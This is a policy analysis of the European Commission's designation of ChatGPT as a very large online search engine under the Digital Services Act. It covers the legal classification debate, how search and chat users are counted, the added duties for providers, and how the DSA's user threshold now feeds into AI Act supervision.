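Counting users probably caused little of ChatGPT's delay. The online retailer Shein opened its EU marketplace to other sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024. The European Commission designated it a very large online platform two months later. The Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) presents this as evidence that the process is fast. OpenAI reported a similar number for ChatGPT, but the wait was five times as long. The Commission first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was, whereas Shein was plainly a marketplace.

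A law written for AI could settle that question in advance, but it would still be slow if it copied the rest of the DSA's procedure. Suppose a chatbot passes 45 million users just after its provider has published a figure. The next figure may be six months away, designation would take another two months if it went as it did for Shein, and the provider would then have four months to comply, for a total of a year. Regulators could shorten the wait for a new figure by asking for an updated count, but the provider would still have four months to comply. Enforcement takes longer still. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), put a typical DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months.

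The AI Act's compute threshold can alert regulators much earlier than a user threshold, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise during training, before the model has any users.

### Why ChatGPT counted as a search engine

Under Article 3(j) of the DSA, a search engine must be an intermediary service but may return results "in any format". According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission's brief public explanation was that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission had not yet published the decision itself when the media-law researcher Tobias Mast commented on it three days later in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026).

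Supporters of designation relied heavily on the words "in any format". Schaal and his co-authors argued in February 2026 that the definition does not require a list of links, so a written answer based on web pages is also a search result. They pointed out that the Commission had taken a "functional approach" in its December 2025 decision against X, deciding who counted as the provider by substance rather than form.

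Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) made a similar case in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They work at AWO, a Brussels consultancy, and had already explored this classification in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. Since then, OpenAI has built search into ChatGPT, and people can make it their browser's default search engine. They also noted that OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024. That would have made it hard for the company to argue that its search feature was something else.

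A search engine must also be an intermediary for other people's information, a condition that is harder for a chatbot to meet because it writes its own answers. Joan Barata, a law professor at Católica University in Porto, told Jahangir that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the DSA's three basic categories (mere conduit, caching and hosting) and that only some of its features were strictly search. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University wrote in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the law assumes an intermediary is essentially neutral towards the content it handles and has no editorial responsibility for it, which is difficult to say of a company whose model generates the text. He conceded that the "any format" wording favoured the Commission.

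Schaal and his co-authors replied that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback to personalise its results. This argument seems weak, since storing feedback does not turn the model's answer into someone else's content. A better reply is that when ChatGPT searches the web and reports the results, it does much the same job as a conventional search engine, which also selects, ranks and summarises what it finds. The comparison fails when ChatGPT answers from its training alone.

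The Commission could also have called ChatGPT a platform. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), by two researchers at the think tank The Future Society, proposed treating it as a hybrid of platform and search engine, partly because it offers custom applications. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) warned that the platform label might have given OpenAI an argument against liability for its model's output. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and the label might have implied that the output was also third-party material.

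### Search users and everyone else

OpenAI's figures include only people who use ChatGPT for search, as a company spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, according to PYMNTS. Vermeulen and Lemoine called the 159.1 million search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users, because most people use the product as a chat that does not necessarily search the web. The designation nevertheless names ChatGPT as a whole.

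It is therefore unclear whether the special duties cover ordinary conversations. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gave the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election and then discusses with it whom to vote for. The DSA should apply to the first exchange but may not apply to the second, although the second could easily influence the vote more. MLex reported that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps.

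A narrow reading has precedent. Vermeulen and Lemoine noted that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. But Article 34 also requires a provider to assess risks from systems related to its service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine thought Snapchat's chat function might be such a system. The broader reading seems more workable, because a single conversation can move in and out of search, and an auditor would have trouble examining only the answers that used search.

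If a chatbot triggers web searches automatically, counting only search users makes the count depend on the provider's design choices. For example, two chatbots might each have 60 million monthly EU users. If one searches the web at least once a month for nearly all of them and the other for only 40 million, only the first passes the threshold. A provider with close to 45 million search users could stay below the threshold by making its chatbot search less often. OpenAI is too far above the threshold for this to matter.

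Platforms have had similar disputes. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and it is an online platform only because of the other sellers. It reported about 83 million users but argued in court that only about 30 million should count, an estimate based on the other sellers' share of its sales. The General Court upheld the designation on 3 September 2025. It held that Zalando could not tell which of the 83 million had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as active recipients.

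The judgment gives companies a reason to keep good records, because a provider that cannot separate its users risks having all of them counted. The same reasoning could help the Commission with a chatbot whose provider cannot separate search from chat, but it would not help much with a model whose developer has no total user count.

By November 2026 ChatGPT was the only chatbot the Commission had designated in its own right. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the decision to matter to any other AI assistant that can search the web. Some chatbots come under the DSA because they are part of a service that is already in the top tier. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

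For Grok, the relevant users are all of X's users, including people who have never used the chatbot. Another company's equally popular chatbot might escape the special duties altogether if it were offered as a separate app. The threshold can thus treat similar systems differently depending on whether their providers offer them within a larger platform or separately.

### What designation adds for an AI service

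The most distinctive addition is access for outside researchers. Vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI, including data to judge whether its countermeasures work. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to study ChatGPT in the same way.

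Schaal and his co-authors also gave publishers' loss of traffic as one of their main reasons for designation. They cited TollBit research that found people click through to sources 95.7% less often from chatbots than from traditional search. The DSA does not make OpenAI pay publishers, but OpenAI's risk assessment must cover media pluralism.

Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that the AI Act gives researchers no comparable right. She thought it was an open question whether access under the DSA could extend to training data, or even to model weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), if researchers needed them to identify a systemic risk. In her view, the DSA also widens the inquiry from risks in the model itself to how people might use it, for instance to spread illegal content.

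A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a repository of the advertisements. Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require safety measures in the application itself, such as an emergency mechanism for users at immediate risk.

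Schaal and his co-authors cited estimates of one large platform's compliance costs, ranging from $150 million to €260 million a year. Lemoine told Jahangir that having to assess important new features before launch could delay their release in Europe if companies did not plan for the assessments.

Some of the duties also fit a chatbot poorly. Mast considered the designation reasonable but observed that legislators had designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content. Barata noted that a platform can publish its moderation policy as a set of rules, while a chatbot's provider implements part of its policy in the model. Designated services must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Bassini asked when a chatbot contains a recommender system, given that it may adapt every answer to information about the user.

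Because the duties attach to a service already in use, they are also a poor means of finding dangerous capabilities before release.

### Counting the users of a model

ChatGPT was an easy case in one respect, because OpenAI runs the service and can see who uses it. But many companies pay for access to a developer's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer knows which companies pay and how many requests they send, but not necessarily how many people use their software. If the developer publishes the model's weights for download, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer may never know they are using it.

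Even complete user figures from every product would not give a reliable total. Suppose one model powers three apps with 20 million, 20 million and 15 million EU users. The sum is 55 million, but many people may use more than one of the apps, so the true number could be anywhere from 20 million to 55 million, above or below the 45-million threshold. Finding it would require matching users across competing companies, which would raise privacy problems. An app may also divide its requests among several models, so its users would count partly toward each.

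In October 2023, Google told the negotiators that it was unclear how anyone could count a model's users, since third parties were likely to deploy the same model in many applications. It added that user numbers change over time and that nobody knows them until after deployment.

In a partial answer that December, researchers at Stanford CRFM listed seven quantities that could stand in for a model's impact on society and considered how regulators might obtain each one.

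| Measure of impact | How regulators could obtain it |
|---|---|
| Customers paying for the model | The developer already knows |
| High-risk AI systems built on the model | Through the EU's register of such systems |
| Users of those high-risk systems | Through the same register |
| High-risk areas in which those systems operate | Through the same register |
| All applications built on the model | Cooperation with distributors, or market surveillance |
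| Users of all those applications | Cooperation with distributors, or market surveillance |
| Queries sent to the model | Cooperation with distributors, or market surveillance |

The register would help only if providers of high-risk systems had to declare which models they used. The researchers suggested extending that duty to all downstream developers, so that regulators could also track models with downloadable weights. They compared this to scientific citations. Scientists cannot see who reads their papers, but later papers list their sources, so a service such as Google Scholar can count the citations.

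This is a good answer to part of Google's objection. Declarations would show which products depend on a model, and regulators could then ask the companies behind the largest ones for user numbers. Declarations would not remove the double counting, and a developer who ignored the rule might be hard to find. The total number of users is the measure closest to the DSA's, but it is also among the hardest on the list to obtain. Paying customers are the easiest to count, which is a practical reason to use the figure of 10,000 registered business users that the AI Act kept.

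Google's point about timing still holds. The Stanford measures would identify a model only after people had begun to rely on it, and better counting could not make such a trigger work before release.

### The user threshold inside the AI Act

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the EU's AI Act and gave the DSA's user threshold a role in AI law. The amendments entered into force on 27 July (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*), and the new supervisory powers have applied since 2 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

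The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has exclusive power to supervise an AI system under the AI Act if the system is a very large online platform or search engine, or if a provider has embedded it in one. Exceptions include AI in law enforcement and certain high-risk systems. The recitals in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) justify this power by the reach of such services and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms".

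Reaching 45 million users can change which authority enforces the AI Act, but it does not in itself add duties under that Act. This matters little for ChatGPT, because the AI Office also supervises any system built on a model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same group. It matters more when a designated shop or social network builds an assistant on another company's model, because national authorities would otherwise supervise that assistant.

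Designation also affects the order in which officials examine a system. The recitals make the DSA's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit the "first point of entry", although the AI Office may still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion. But officials need the company's agreement to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, which could prevent the AI Office from acting on a problem found in a DSA investigation.

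The AI Act had already given the DSA a role for the models inside these services. The November 2023 draft recital on models embedded in a very large online platform or search engine became recital 118 of the final Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*. It kept its exception for significant risks that the DSA does not cover. A frontier model's ability to help with biological weapons should fall within that exception, since a DSA audit of a search engine is unlikely to test for it.
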